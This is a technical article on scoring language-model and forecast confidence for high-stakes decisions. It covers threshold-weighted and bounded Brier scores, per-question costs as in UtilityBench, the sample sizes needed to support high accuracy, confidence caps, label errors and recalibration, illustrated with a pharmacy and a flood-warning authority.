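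Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) used net benefit to criticize the Brier score in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. Their main example is a cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes in 20% of patients, where missing the spread is far worse than an unnecessary operation. In this example, the Brier score ranks a specific test above a sensitive one. It also ranks a model that badly underestimates risk above operating on everyone, with scores of 0.18 and 0.80 (lower is better). At a 5% threshold, though, operating on everyone has the higher net benefit, 0.16 against 0.09.

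They also compared a model that underestimates risk with one that overestimates it. The first has the better Brier score (0.154 against 0.171), but the second has the higher net benefit at a 5% decision threshold. The pattern reverses when the disease is common and treatment is harmful.

Assel and colleagues object to choosing a clinical model by its Brier score, and the objection is sound. They attribute the problem to prevalence, because when few patients are sick, a simple count of errors consists mostly of false positives. Thresholds explain the problem more directly. If only thresholds from 5% to 20% are plausible, 85% of the Brier score's weight lies on implausible ones. Flores and colleagues interpret the objection this way. Assel and colleagues don't reject the score altogether, and they use it themselves in the early stages of building models.

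A single threshold works well when people agree on how bad each kind of error is. When they disagree, Vickers and colleagues plot net benefit over a range of thresholds and recommend a model that has the highest net benefit throughout the range. Their prostate curve stops at 20% because they think no patient or doctor could reasonably require a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. If two curves cross inside the range, as those of J and K do between 0.95 and 0.99, the method has no rule for choosing between the two models.

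Vickers and colleagues also argue that there is no point in evaluating a model if nobody knows the threshold, because nobody can then use the model to decide anything. That is true at the moment of decision, but a developer or buyer often has to pick a model long before meeting the users who know their own thresholds.

### A bounded interval

Flores and colleagues fill this gap by averaging the threshold loss over an interval from a to b and ignoring all other thresholds. The calculation takes little more than the ordinary Brier score. First clip the stated confidence, which means raising any value below a to a and lowering any value above b to b. Call the result r. The average threshold loss is then

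(r² − a²) / (2(b − a)) if the answer is wrong,

((1 − r)² − (1 − b)²) / (2(b − a)) if it is right.

The subtracted terms remove the loss that even a perfect forecast would otherwise get from clipping. The formula printed in the paper lacks the factor of 2 in the denominator, so it gives twice the average. The printed formula for bounded log loss has its sign reversed, which would reverse a ranking. The correct version, before averaging, is ln((1 − a)/(1 − r)) for a wrong answer and ln(b/r) for a right one.

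This is the bounded Brier score for single answers over thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99:

| Stated confidence | Loss if right | Loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0.010 | 0.480 |
| 0.98 | 0.004 | 0.724 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.970 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.970 |

The score is proper because it is a sum of threshold losses. When an answer's chance of being right is inside the interval, any misstatement of it raises the expected loss. The score isn't strictly proper, though, because it is flat outside the interval. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, every stated confidence up to 0.95 has the same expected loss, 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024. Two models can therefore tie on this score even if one is badly calibrated at 0.50. This doesn't matter to the pharmacy, which would never act on such an answer. An evaluator who cares about calibration outside the interval can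 add the ordinary Brier score with a small weight, which makes the total strictly proper.

The ends of the interval matter more. J and K write their own answers, so they should be compared on a score that includes credit for right answers, (1 − t)y − L_t, averaged over the interval. From 0.95 to 0.99 with equal stakes, J scores 0.0150 and K scores 0.0153. They are nearly tied because their curves cross in the middle of the interval. From 0.98 to 0.995, J scores 0.0045 and K scores 0.0008.

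Choosing an interval of thresholds also leaves the unit of utility undecided. If the gain from a right answer is the same at every threshold, the stake rises from 20 at 0.95 to 100 at 0.99, and J leads K by 0.48 to 0.42 over that interval. For the river authority, the average loss over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.04 is 0.0033 for M and 0.0050 for N.

Flores and colleagues suggest setting the limits of the threshold range with the reasoning that doctors already use for decision curves. The lower limit is the point below which the harm of acting would outweigh any realistic benefit, and the upper limit is the point above which nobody would demand so much certainty before acting.

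Studies don't always base their thresholds only on the consequences of intervening or not. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* uses thresholds from 5% to 20% for bleeding after tonsil surgery. The upper limit reflects consequences, because it would be unreasonable not to intervene when the risk is above 20%. But the paper sets the lower limit above the typical bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5%, and how often patients bleed doesn't determine how harmful bleeding is. If the intervention is only closer monitoring, it could be worthwhile at a predicted risk of 2%.

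Flores and colleagues reran the simulation of Assel and colleagues using a Brier score bounded to thresholds from 5% to 20%. The sensitive test now beats the specific one, scoring 0.12 against 0.18 on their doubled scale, where lower is better. Treating everyone scores 0.20, since it does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%. One row of the rerun looks wrong because a model labeled well calibrated has a worse Brier score than one labeled as underestimating risk. This can't happen if both models rank patients in the same order, as they did in the original design. The comparison of the two tests doesn't depend on that row and can be checked by hand.

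Flores and colleagues have published a Python package, briertools, that calculates bounded scores and draws the curves.

### A distribution of thresholds

An interval counts a threshold of 0.989 fully and one of 0.991 not at all. A density can fade out gradually instead. Hand recommends Beta distributions for this, and Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, use them to describe patients who disagree about treatment. If F(q) is the share of thresholds below q, m(q) is the integral of t times the density up to q, and μ is the average threshold, their loss is

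m(q) if the event doesn't happen, and 1 − F(q) + m(q) − μ if it does.

For a calibrated model, a rescaled version of this score equals Hand's H measure. For other models, the rescaled score also penalizes miscalibration, which does not affect the H measure.

In one simulation, two calibrated models have the same ROC area and the same Brier score. With a Beta(2, 5) density, which puts most of its weight on low thresholds, their losses are 0.096 and 0.073, so a doctor worried about missed cases has a clear reason to prefer the second model.

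The harm done by each kind of error has to enter the score through the thresholds. Multiplying the squared errors by that harm produces a score that isn't proper. If each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, a model that is right 95% of the time gets its best expected score by stating 0.95/(0.95 + 0.05 × 99), or 16% confidence. Zhu and colleagues also criticize an earlier "weighted Brier score" of this kind as hard to interpret.

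Flores and colleagues object that practitioners can't easily say how widely a Beta distribution should spread. Zhu and colleagues had already argued that a roughly correct density is enough. On data from men with prostate cancer, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15), which both peak at 0.125, ranked the models consistently, while Beta(4, 3) and the ordinary Brier score gave a different order.

That reassurance doesn't carry over to thresholds near 1. Here are two Beta distributions that both have an average of 0.99, with equal stakes:

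| Density | Standard deviation | Weight below 0.95 | Score for J | Score for K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(99, 1) | 0.01 | 0.6% | 0.0036 | 0.0022 |
| Beta(9.9, 0.1) | 0.03 | 6% | 0.0057 | 0.0067 |

J scores better with the narrow distribution and K with the wide one. A pharmacist who is confident that her average threshold is 0.99 would still have little idea whether the standard deviation is 0.01 or 0.03, so the objection from Flores and colleagues applies here.

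An evaluator can estimate the spread of decision thresholds without asking for it directly. Zhu and colleagues describe a procedure for this, adapted from 2010 work by Tsalatsanis and colleagues. The evaluator explains the decision framework to physicians, shows them realistic patients with estimated risks, and records whom they would treat. The evaluator then infers a distribution of thresholds from their decisions.

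Suppose ten pharmacists see answers with confidences of 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995, and mark the ones they would rely on without checking. The lowest confidence marked is 0.95 for one pharmacist, 0.98 for three, 0.99 for four and 0.995 for two. Each pharmacist's threshold lies between their lowest marked confidence and the next one down. The evaluator can spread each pharmacist's weight evenly over that gap, without using a Beta distribution. With this weighting, J and K are almost level if the stakes are equal, but J leads by 0.40 to 0.27 if the gain from right answers is constant.

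The procedure assumes that people respond consistently to such numbers. A doctor who has watched thousands of patients may have a sense of what a 10% risk means, but few people can have a sense of the difference between 0.99 and 0.995. For probabilities that close to 1, asking how many right answers would make up for a wrong one is probably more reliable, even if the replies are rough.

A distribution of thresholds also leaves out how much is at stake in each decision. Zhu and colleagues give the example of cancer surgery, where young patients might have a threshold of 0.1 and old patients 0.2 because the young gain more years of life. If surgery is an equal burden for both, the net benefit of a needed operation is nine times that burden for a young patient and four times for an old one. Adding the burden back gives stakes of 10 and 5. A density that only counts patients therefore gives a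 young patient's decision half the weight it should have relative to an old patient's.

### A cost for each question

The pharmacy's questions carry different risks, since some are about throat lozenges and others about blood thinners. In UtilityBench, Lei and colleagues assign each question its own penalty for a wrong answer and derive the decision thresholds from those penalties.

Half of its 15,000 questions come from 17 existing datasets in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The other half have no proper answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out information. The model being tested should refuse these or ask for clarification. To set the penalty for failing each question, Lei and colleagues showed language models four questions at a time and had them pick the ones where a failure would do the most and the least harm. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard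 way to turn such choices into positions on one scale.

The threshold for answering is again (L − C)/(1 + L), where L is the cost of a wrong answer and C that of a needless refusal. The table gives the utility score, called UtilityAUC, for six of the 20 models, with C = 2:

| Model | UtilityAUC | Right on answerable questions | Refused when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.82 | 62% | 92% |
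| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.78 | 70% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.75 | 55% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.73 | 75% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.67 | 66% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.64 | 60% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most accurate of the 20 models on answerable questions and DeepSeek V3.2 is the least accurate, yet DeepSeek has higher utility. GPT-5.6 Sol gained in fields where errors have minor consequences but lost more in fields where the consequences are serious. Letting models reason before answering didn't fix this. In all four models Lei and colleagues tested, reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but lowered the rate of correct refusals. MiMo V2.5's accuracy rose by 13 points, but its utility fell from 0.75 to 0.69.

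Models should refuse to answer half the benchmark's questions, so these results depend heavily on refusal behavior that matters less to a user whose questions nearly all have answers.

The models also seem poor at judging harm on their own. Lei and colleagues told four of them to consider the risk of each question before answering. In three of the four, this raised utility less than a simple hint about refusing did.

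UtilityAUC shares the risk-coverage area's weakness as a measure of confidence, because it also depends only on how a model ranks its responses. The main results use even less information, only whether the model answered or refused. Adding the models' self-reported confidence raised the score by about 3 to 6 points out of 100, so the self-reports carried useful information.

An evaluator of confidence could use the benchmark's penalties to score each question by its own threshold loss, multiplied by the stake 1 + L. For L = 99 and C = 2, the loss would be 97 for acting on a wrong answer and 3 for leaving a right one unused. This score is proper, and the mix of questions directly determines its weighting.

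The ranking can depend on that mix. Suppose some of the pharmacy's questions have L = 9, the rest have L = 99, and refusing costs nothing. K leads if more than about 52% of the questions have L = 9, and J leads otherwise. A benchmark for this use should therefore sample from the questions customers ask.

The refusal cost, C, needs the same care, because the ranking of the 20 models shifts once C reaches about 8. The threshold formula suggests that this happens because a higher C lowers the confidence a model needs before it should answer. At C = 8, a model should attempt every answerable question with an error cost, L, below 8, however unsure it is. At C = 64, even a question with L = 99 has a threshold of 0.35. C is low for a pharmacy that can pass hard questions to a pharmacist within minutes and high for a telephone line with nobody on call at night.

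Setting a penalty for each question fails when the harm depends on who is asking. A student revising for an exam and a nurse at a bedside can type the same question about insulin. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that neither penalty is constant in real use. The method is easier to apply to floods, because the authority knows when a festival has brought 5,000 people to the riverbank and can raise the penalty for a miss that night.

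### Averaging over how common the event is

Sometimes people know the costs of errors well but not how often the event will occur where they use the model. For this case, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* fixes the cost ratio and averages over a range of prevalences. It assumes that the proportion of sick patients varies between settings, but that sick patients as a group look the same in every setting, as do healthy patients. For each prevalence in the plausible range, the evaluator can then correct each predicted probability by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new odds of disease to the old, and reweight the test cases to match the new prevalence. The final score is the average of the resulting losses over the range.

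The method suits the river authority, which may want to use M or N on other rivers. The table shows the cost over 10,000 nights when the authority corrects the probabilities for each river and keeps its threshold at 0.02.

| Nights with floods | Cost of M | Cost of N |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 980 | 540 |
| 0.5% | 1,160 | 1,275 |
| 1% | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| 5% | 3,323 | 9,500 |

M ranks first under any average over rates from 0.5% to 5%. At 5%, the risk on N's quiet nights rises to 2.6%, so the authority would have to warn every night if it used N. At 0.2%, N ranks first, because the risk on M's alarm nights falls just below the threshold and the authority would never warn if it used M.

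Averaging over prevalence is another way of weighting thresholds, as Brümmer and Doddington pointed out in 2013. If a test set has floods on half its nights, a threshold of 0.02 on a river with 1% floods corresponds to a threshold of 0.67 on that test set, and on a river with 5% floods to 0.28. Keeping the threshold at 0.02 and varying the prevalence from 1% to 5% therefore amounts to restricting the weighting to test-set thresholds between 0.28 and 0.67. A hydrologist can specify the weighting more easily this way, because flood rates are much easier to estimate than a density of thresholds.

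The method is a poor fit for the pharmacy. There the "event" is that the model's answer is right, so its prevalence is the model's accuracy. When accuracy falls because customers ask harder questions than those in the test, the kinds of errors change too. A model may assign the same confidence to wrong answers about a new drug as to right answers about aspirin, and correcting the odds can't fix that.

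### Whole curves and worst cases

An evaluator can also publish the full Murphy diagram or decision curve and leave the choice of weighting to readers. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* similarly advises researchers to report the Brier score together with measures of calibration and separation and, for clinical use, net benefit or decision curves. A reader who knows her threshold can then compare models at that threshold. But a buyer comparing 20 models over 1,000 thresholds still has to summarize the results, and a developer can highlight the range of thresholds where its own model is ahead.

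Theorists have tried to avoid choosing a weighting by protecting every possible user at once. Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) call a forecaster U-calibrated if no user with payoffs within a fixed range would have done noticeably better by ignoring the forecasts and always relying on the overall rate of events. They proved that a forecaster can achieve this on any sequence of events, with total regret that grows only as the square root of the number of forecasts. Ordinary calibration error must grow faster in the worst case.

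Hu and Wu (2024) set a stricter standard, calibration decision loss. It is the most that any user with bounded payoffs could gain from learning how often the event happens at each stated probability. They found a forecasting method that keeps this loss almost as low as the loss under the weaker standard.

The measure improves on calibration error because it considers one user at a time. Suppose a model states confidences of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 equally often, and each is 0.05 too high, so the calibration error is 0.05. A user choosing between two options is misled only when their decision threshold lies between the model's actual accuracy and its stated confidence. Those ranges are 0.55 to 0.60, 0.70 to 0.75 and 0.85 to 0.90. They don't overlap, so the user is misled on at most a third of the questions.

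In a high-stakes use, a "bounded" loss can still be large. Suppose a model states 0.99 when it is right 96% of the time. A user with a threshold of 0.99, or just below it, loses about 0.03 per question if her best and worst outcomes are 1 apart, which seems small. The pharmacist's outcomes run from a gain of 1 to a loss of 99, so for her the same loss is about 3 per question, as much as she gains from three right answers. A guarantee that covers all users equally has to put their outcomes on a common scale, which hides how much the users with the most at stake can lose.

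These measures also can't distinguish between calibrated models. J, K, M and N all have a calibration decision loss of zero, and so does a model that always predicts the base rate. The worst-case approach is more useful as a test that models must pass before anyone compares their scores.

Comparing worst cases over a narrower range of thresholds does help with the choice. Over thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, with a constant gain of 1, J falls short of K by at most 0.16, at a threshold of 0.95, while K falls short of J by as much as 0.40, at 0.985. A cautious buyer who won't put weights on those thresholds can choose J because its largest shortfall is smaller, though she still has to choose an interval and a unit.

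### Scores for the pharmacy and the river authority

For the pharmacy, a bounded-threshold score from 0.98 to 0.995 seems the best fit, provided its pharmacists agree that a wrong dose is between 49 and 199 times as bad as a right answer is good. The gain from a right answer probably varies little from one customer to the next, while the harm of a wrong dose varies a lot, so the gain should be the constant. The score for each answer is then:

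| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.985 | 0.33 | −19 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | −46 |
| 0.995 or more | 1 | −91 |

J scores 0.32 and K 0.05. If the pharmacy can sort its questions by danger, it should score each group at that group's own threshold.

For the river authority, the loss from a missed flood is roughly the same for everyone who depends on the warning, and what varies is the cost of responding to it. That is the case of equal stakes, so the bounded Brier score fits. Over thresholds from 0.01 to 0.04 it charges these losses:

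| Stated chance of a flood | Loss if it floods | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 0.975 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.647 | 0.005 |
| 3% | 0.322 | 0.013 |
| 4% or more | 0 | 0.025 |

M is better than N at every threshold in this range, and J is better than K throughout the pharmacy's range, so neither the spread of thresholds within the range nor the unit of utility can change which model is better. An evaluator should plot the curves over the range first, because a result like this can make a long argument about densities unnecessary. How the range is chosen matters less than getting it roughly right, as in the breast-cancer study.

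Both rankings also hold if the limits are slightly wrong. J stays ahead until the pharmacy's lower limit drops to about 0.93, and M stays ahead until the authority's upper limit reaches about 0.08. The evidence for J is less secure than it looks from these margins, because in a test of 1,000 questions, the estimate that J is right 99.5% of the time when it is most confident would depend on about three wrong answers.

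## Measuring performance at very high thresholds

Performance at very high thresholds is hard to measure because it depends on rare errors. If the pharmacy's test of 1,000 questions found three errors among model J's 600 most confident answers, J's true error rate on such answers could be from 0.1% to 1.5% (a 95% confidence interval). At a threshold of 0.99, J's payoff could therefore be as high as 0.54 per question or as low as −0.27, so the test can't show whether using J is better than abstaining.

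### How many confident answers a test needs

Suppose a model gives n confident answers and all are correct. If its true error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate, which is close to 3/n because ln 20 is about 3. Showing with 95% confidence that accuracy is at least 99% therefore takes about 300 answers if all are correct, and more if any are wrong.

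| Accuracy to support | Answers needed, no errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, gets almost the same counts from a Bayesian argument: 58 consecutive correct answers for a 95% threshold, 298 for 99% and 597 for 99.5%.

These counts include only confident answers, so a benchmark may need many more questions. If a model is that confident on only one question in ten, finding 300 such answers takes 3,000 questions. Many benchmarks are too small to establish very high accuracy, even if the model makes no mistakes. A perfect score on the 200 questions of ConfidenceBench would support an accuracy of at least 98.5%, and a perfect score on the 60 AIME problems would support at least 95%.

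It takes far less data to expose an overconfident model. A well-calibrated model that states 0.99 has only a 0.4% chance of getting two of its first ten answers wrong. Correcting overconfidence takes little data for the same reason. Wu and colleagues recalibrated GPT-oss-120b on SimpleQA by replacing each stated confidence with one fitted to the observed accuracy, which raised its BAS from −0.66 to about 0 with only 50 labeled answers. Fifty were enough because the model was right on only 12% of the questions and the correction mostly lowered its confidence, but they could never justify raising a confidence to 0.99.

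Small samples also mislead evaluators who use them to pick a cut-off. Brom used 2,000 requests to a virtual assistant to test models that choose among given options and return a probability. In each trial, he drew 1,000 labeled requests and chose the lowest cut-off at which the accepted answers seemed at least 99% accurate. Across all 2,000 requests, the accuracy of answers accepted at that cut-off was below 99% in 39% to 53% of the trials. Shortfalls were this common because the method chooses a cut-off where the estimated accuracy only just reaches the target.

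Rules that required a statistical lower bound above 99% failed in less than 4% of trials, but they accepted fewer answers. For the commercial model Jev in Portuguese, one such rule accepted 338 requests per 1,000 instead of 848. These bounds also hold only for data similar to the sample. When Brom set Jev's cut-off on English requests, the cut-off met the 95% accuracy target in only 8 of 51 other language versions.

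### Whether weighted scores can tell models apart

Putting the weight on high thresholds makes a score depend on fewer cases. The table shows roughly how many questions the pharmacy would need for an 80% chance that a 95% confidence interval for the difference between J and K excludes zero. These numbers are calculated as if J and K make errors independently. The pharmacy would need fewer questions if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

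| Score | Model it favors | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | K | 560 |
| Accuracy minus Brier score | K | 560 |
| BAS | K | 820 |
| Bounded-threshold score, 0.98 to 0.995 | J | 3,200 |

The familiar scores give a clear result much sooner, but they favor the model that is worse for this use. An evaluator can do this calculation before collecting any data. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023) generalizes it. The paper measures a score's reliability by its chance of rejecting a wrong forecast, then finds the smallest sample that makes this chance high enough.

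Rare hazards cause the same difficulty at the low end of the scale. The river authority's 10,000 nights would take 27 years to record. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared two forecasts for 10,000 map cells. One gave every cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and the other gave a third of that. Even if the first forecast is exactly right, the confidence interval for the score difference includes zero 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% of the time with log loss.

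A single earthquake accounts for the gap between those two figures. The Brier score favors the true forecast if there are at least 13 earthquakes, and log loss does if there are at least 12. Each score's break-even frequency is the average of the thresholds between the two forecasts under that score's weighting, which is 0.067% for the Brier score and 0.061% for log loss. Changing the weighting moves this point but adds no information. For an 80% chance of a clear result with the Brier score, an evaluator would need about 54 earthquakes, which means more than 50,000 cells.

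*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) found that weighted scores add little statistical power for continuous quantities such as inflation. One simulation compared two forecasts that differed only in the upper half of the range, using samples of 100. When the true distribution had few extremes, weighting high values helped the tests pick the better forecast. When it had many extremes, the chance of picking the better forecast fell towards zero as the weighting shifted to higher values, and for two of the three weighted scores the chance of picking the worse one rose. When no observation reaches the weighted region, the score depends only on the forecasts and favors whichever gives extremes less probability.

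The pharmacy's bounded-threshold score has a similar weakness. Suppose two models give the same answers, 98% of them right. One always gives a confidence of 0.98, which matches its accuracy, and scores 0 because nobody with a threshold in the range from 0.98 to 0.995 acts on its answers. The other always gives 0.995 and scores 1 for a right answer and −91 for a wrong one, an average of about −0.85. In a small test, the overconfident model often ranks first because it has made too few errors to bring its average below 0.

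| Questions in the test | Chance that the overconfident model ranks first |
|---|---|
| 50 | 36% |
| 100 | 40% |
| 500 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

An ordinary confidence interval may not account for rare errors. If J gave 200 answers, each with a 0.995 chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be 37%. All 200 would then have the same score, and the usual formula, which estimates uncertainty from the spread of the scores, would give an uncertainty of zero, as if J never made such errors. In that case, the evaluator should use the 3/n bound on the error rate instead.

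However, *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) reports simulations in which several unweighted scores couldn't distinguish two forecasts of several quantities at once, but weighted versions could, especially at high thresholds. Weighting probably helps most when the models differ mainly in the range that matters, because it removes noise from outside that range. It can't make up for having almost no informative cases there.

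Lerch and colleagues show that evaluating forecasts only on the nights that flooded, or only on the wrong answers, rewards excessive warnings. They built a forecast that was deliberately far too high. Its mean squared error was 6.96, against 0.67 for the ideal forecast, but on the largest 5% of outcomes it had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. Evaluators can safely select cases by stated confidence instead, for example by checking how often answers given with 0.99 confidence are right.

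### The cap on confidence as a choice of weighting

Wu and colleagues clip confidence at 0.9999, which gives zero weight to every threshold above that cap and so turns BAS into a bounded-threshold score. The choice of cap largely determines the penalty for a fully confident error.

| Cap | Score for a wrong answer at full confidence | Flawless answers needed to support that confidence |
|---|---|---|
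| 0.99 | −3.62 | 300 |
| 0.999 | −5.91 | 3,000 |
| 0.9999 | −8.21 | 30,000 |
| 0.999999 | −12.82 | 3 million |

Even if a model answered all 1,000 SimpleQA questions correctly, the results could only establish that its accuracy is at least about 99.7%. At the benchmark's cap, BAS puts 37% of its weight on thresholds above that. The benchmark can show that a model is unsafe for users with those thresholds, but not that it is safe.

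The size of the large negative scores in the benchmark depends as much on the cap as on the model. The lowest, −6.52, belongs to Phi-4, a small open-weight model, on AIME. Its accuracy of 15% and calibration error of 84.7% imply an average confidence of about 99.7%, so it must have given nearly all its wrong answers with close to full confidence. With a cap of 0.99, the same answers would score about −2.9. GPT-4o's −5.06 on AIME would rise to at least −3.2. Both models are badly overconfident whichever cap is used.

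The cap may also affect rankings. On SimpleQA, Mistral Small scores −1.63, ahead of Llama 3.3 at −2.97. The published figures are consistent with about 35% of Llama's answers being wrong at full confidence, and with Mistral Small giving most of its wrong answers a confidence near 0.95. If so, lowering the cap to 0.99 would raise Llama's score to about −1.4 and put it ahead of Mistral Small.

An evaluator should set the cap at the highest threshold that real users have, and publish the score at a second cap as well. If the test is too small to measure performance at that threshold, lowering the cap makes the score more stable but leaves out the most cautious users. It is better to report that the test can't measure how well the model performs for them.

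### Wrong labels

A wrong label can make a right answer count as an error. Under BAS, this lowers the answer's score by −ln(1 − q), where q is the model's confidence. The drop is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95, 4.6 at 0.99 and 9.21 at the cap of 0.9999. If a model is always right and always fully confident, a 1% rate of wrong labels lowers its average score by about 0.09.

Wrong labels distort a score much more when it counts only high thresholds. With the pharmacy's score, a model loses 92 points for each right answer at 0.995 confidence that is labeled wrong. If 1% of labels are wrong, J's score falls from 0.32 to −0.23 and K's from 0.05 to −0.14. Both models then look harmful, and K ranks above J.

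If 1% of the labels are wrong, a model that never makes a mistake appears to be 99% accurate, however many questions the test has. Evaluators then can't show that a model is accurate enough for a threshold of 0.995 without first correcting the labels.

On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the reference. Its verdicts agreed with human ones on all 200 randomly chosen answers they checked. By the 3/n rule, the judge could still be wrong up to 1.5% of the time. The check is weaker evidence about right answers marked wrong, because only about a fifth of the models' answers were right. If the sample was typical, it contained about 40 right answers, and the judge could be wrong about as many as 7% of those.

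These errors can't explain the negative scores on SimpleQA, where the best score was −0.48, because a 1.5% rate of wrong labels shifts BAS by at most 0.14. But on MedQA, the leading models are only 0.02 or 0.03 apart. If 1% of the answers in the exam's key were wrong, a model that states a confidence of 0.95 would lose about 0.03. Every model is scored against the same key, so part of this loss cancels out in a comparison, but the more confident models would lose more.

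To support a claim that the label error rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator has to check about 3,000 labels without finding a mistake. An evaluator with a limited budget should start with the confident answers marked wrong, because there are few of them and each one moves the score a lot. But this finds only label errors that make models look worse than they are, so the evaluator also needs to check a random sample of the confident answers marked right.

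### Coarse confidence

Even with perfect labels, a model may not use enough different confidence values for a fine weighting to matter. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, collected 10,705 answers from Gemma 2, a model with only two billion parameters. The model used 8 distinct values when it stated its confidence with its answers, and 13 when it graded them in a separate step.

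If a model states only 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00, every user with a threshold from 0.95 up to 1 acts on the same answers, those marked 1.00. Over that range, the average loss is

t × (share of answers acted on that are wrong, out of all answers) + (1 − t) × (share of right answers left unused, out of all answers),

which is a straight line in t. A weighted score therefore depends on only two facts about the weighting in that gap, its total weight and its average threshold. With equal stakes, an even spread from 0.95 to 0.99 gives exactly the same score as putting all the weight on 0.97. The average threshold still matters. If answers marked 1.00 are right 98% of the time, acting on them helps a user at 0.96 and harms one at 0.99.

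Coarse confidence also limits what users can do with the model. The table shows the largest share of answers that Alves and Vermeersch could accept while keeping those answers at a target accuracy. They trained the probe, which reads the model's internal state, on about 75,000 graded answers.

| Source of confidence | 90% target | 95% target | 97% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated with the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
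| Model grading its own answer | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Token probabilities | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Probe | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |

The model's stated confidence had a smaller calibration error than the probe (0.07 against 0.22) but was useless for picking out reliable answers. The study has no target above 97%, and nearly all its questions require the model to find an answer in a given passage. On six other datasets, the share of answers that could be accepted using the probe at the 95% target fell from 62% to 21%.

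Stronger models probably separate their answers better, but their confidence values can be coarse too. Qwen3-32B, which is sixteen times as large, also used eight values in the sentiment test. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and Brom found that it gave 1.00 to 728 of 1,000 Portuguese requests. It was right on 724 of these, so its true accuracy on them could be from 98.6% to 99.85%. A user with a threshold of 0.99 can't tell from this whether to act on these answers, or use the stated confidence to pick out the safer ones.

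Sampling doesn't easily provide a finer scale. With ten replies per question, the share that agree can't take any value between 0.9 and 1, where most of the pharmacy's decisions lie. For a model like this, the pharmacy would learn more from labeling another thousand of the model's most confident answers than from refining the weighting.

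## When decisions do not follow the stated confidence

A proper score measures the results for someone who acts exactly when the stated confidence passes her threshold. Real decisions often don't follow this rule. A deployer with labeled answers can correct the confidence before using it, and a clinic may have room for only 20 cases a day, whatever their probabilities. A model that makes its own decisions may not act on the confidence it stated.

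### Correcting the confidence first

The usual correction is isotonic regression, which uses labeled answers to fit a non-decreasing function from stated confidence to observed accuracy. If answers marked 0.95 are right 40% of the time, the deployer reads 0.95 as 0.40. The function can map neighboring confidence values to the same accuracy, but it never reverses their order.

A deployer can make this correction without choosing a weighting. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that the function with the best Brier score on the labeled answers also has the best log loss, and the same holds for any other proper score.

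Wu and colleagues tried the correction on five models, fitting it on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and testing it on another 1,000. The last two columns of the table are calculated from each model's accuracy in the main benchmark, which may differ slightly from its accuracy in this test.

| Model | BAS, raw | BAS, corrected | BAS if confidence always equals overall accuracy | BAS with perfect separation |
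|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.19 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.20 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.12 |

The correction cut calibration error from between 61% and 89% to 6% or less, but it left BAS near 0, the score a program gets by always abstaining. It removed the harm but provided very little useful information. A model with accuracy a that states a confidence of a for every answer has a BAS of a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a), and the corrected scores are all within 0.01 of that. Llama would have scored 0.19 if its confidence had perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

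Fewer than 50 labeled answers removed most of the harm for GPT-oss-120b. Its BAS was −0.07 with 10 labels, −0.02 with 25, and about 0 with 50. Going from 50 to 1,000 brought no further gain.

Before the correction, putting more weight on high thresholds greatly lowered these models' scores. After it, their confidence is probably low for nearly every answer, so users with high thresholds abstain. An evaluator who counted only thresholds above 0.9 would find all five models tied at or near 0. The weighting still matters on easier questions, because one calibrated model can be better at some thresholds and another at others, as C and D were.

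### When the new questions are different

A correction is less reliable when later answers differ from the labeled ones. Suppose answers marked 1.00 are right 99.5% of the time in a pharmacy's labeled data, but only 97% of the time once customers start asking about newer drugs. If a right answer gains 1, the average payoff for a user with a threshold of 0.5 falls from 0.99 to 0.94. At a threshold of 0.99, it falls from 0.50 to −2.00. A score that puts more weight on high thresholds therefore depends more on the correction still being valid.

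Brom found that a cut-off set on English requests rarely worked in other languages. Brom also found that ordinary typing errors made the models miss an accuracy target they had met on clean text, and that a single typo could change a decision made with a probability of 0.9999. When requests changed over time in a way that made the model worse, rechecking the cut-off on each new batch kept accuracy on target more often than the alternatives did. That result comes from an exploratory analysis, but rechecking is sensible for anyone who relies on a correction.

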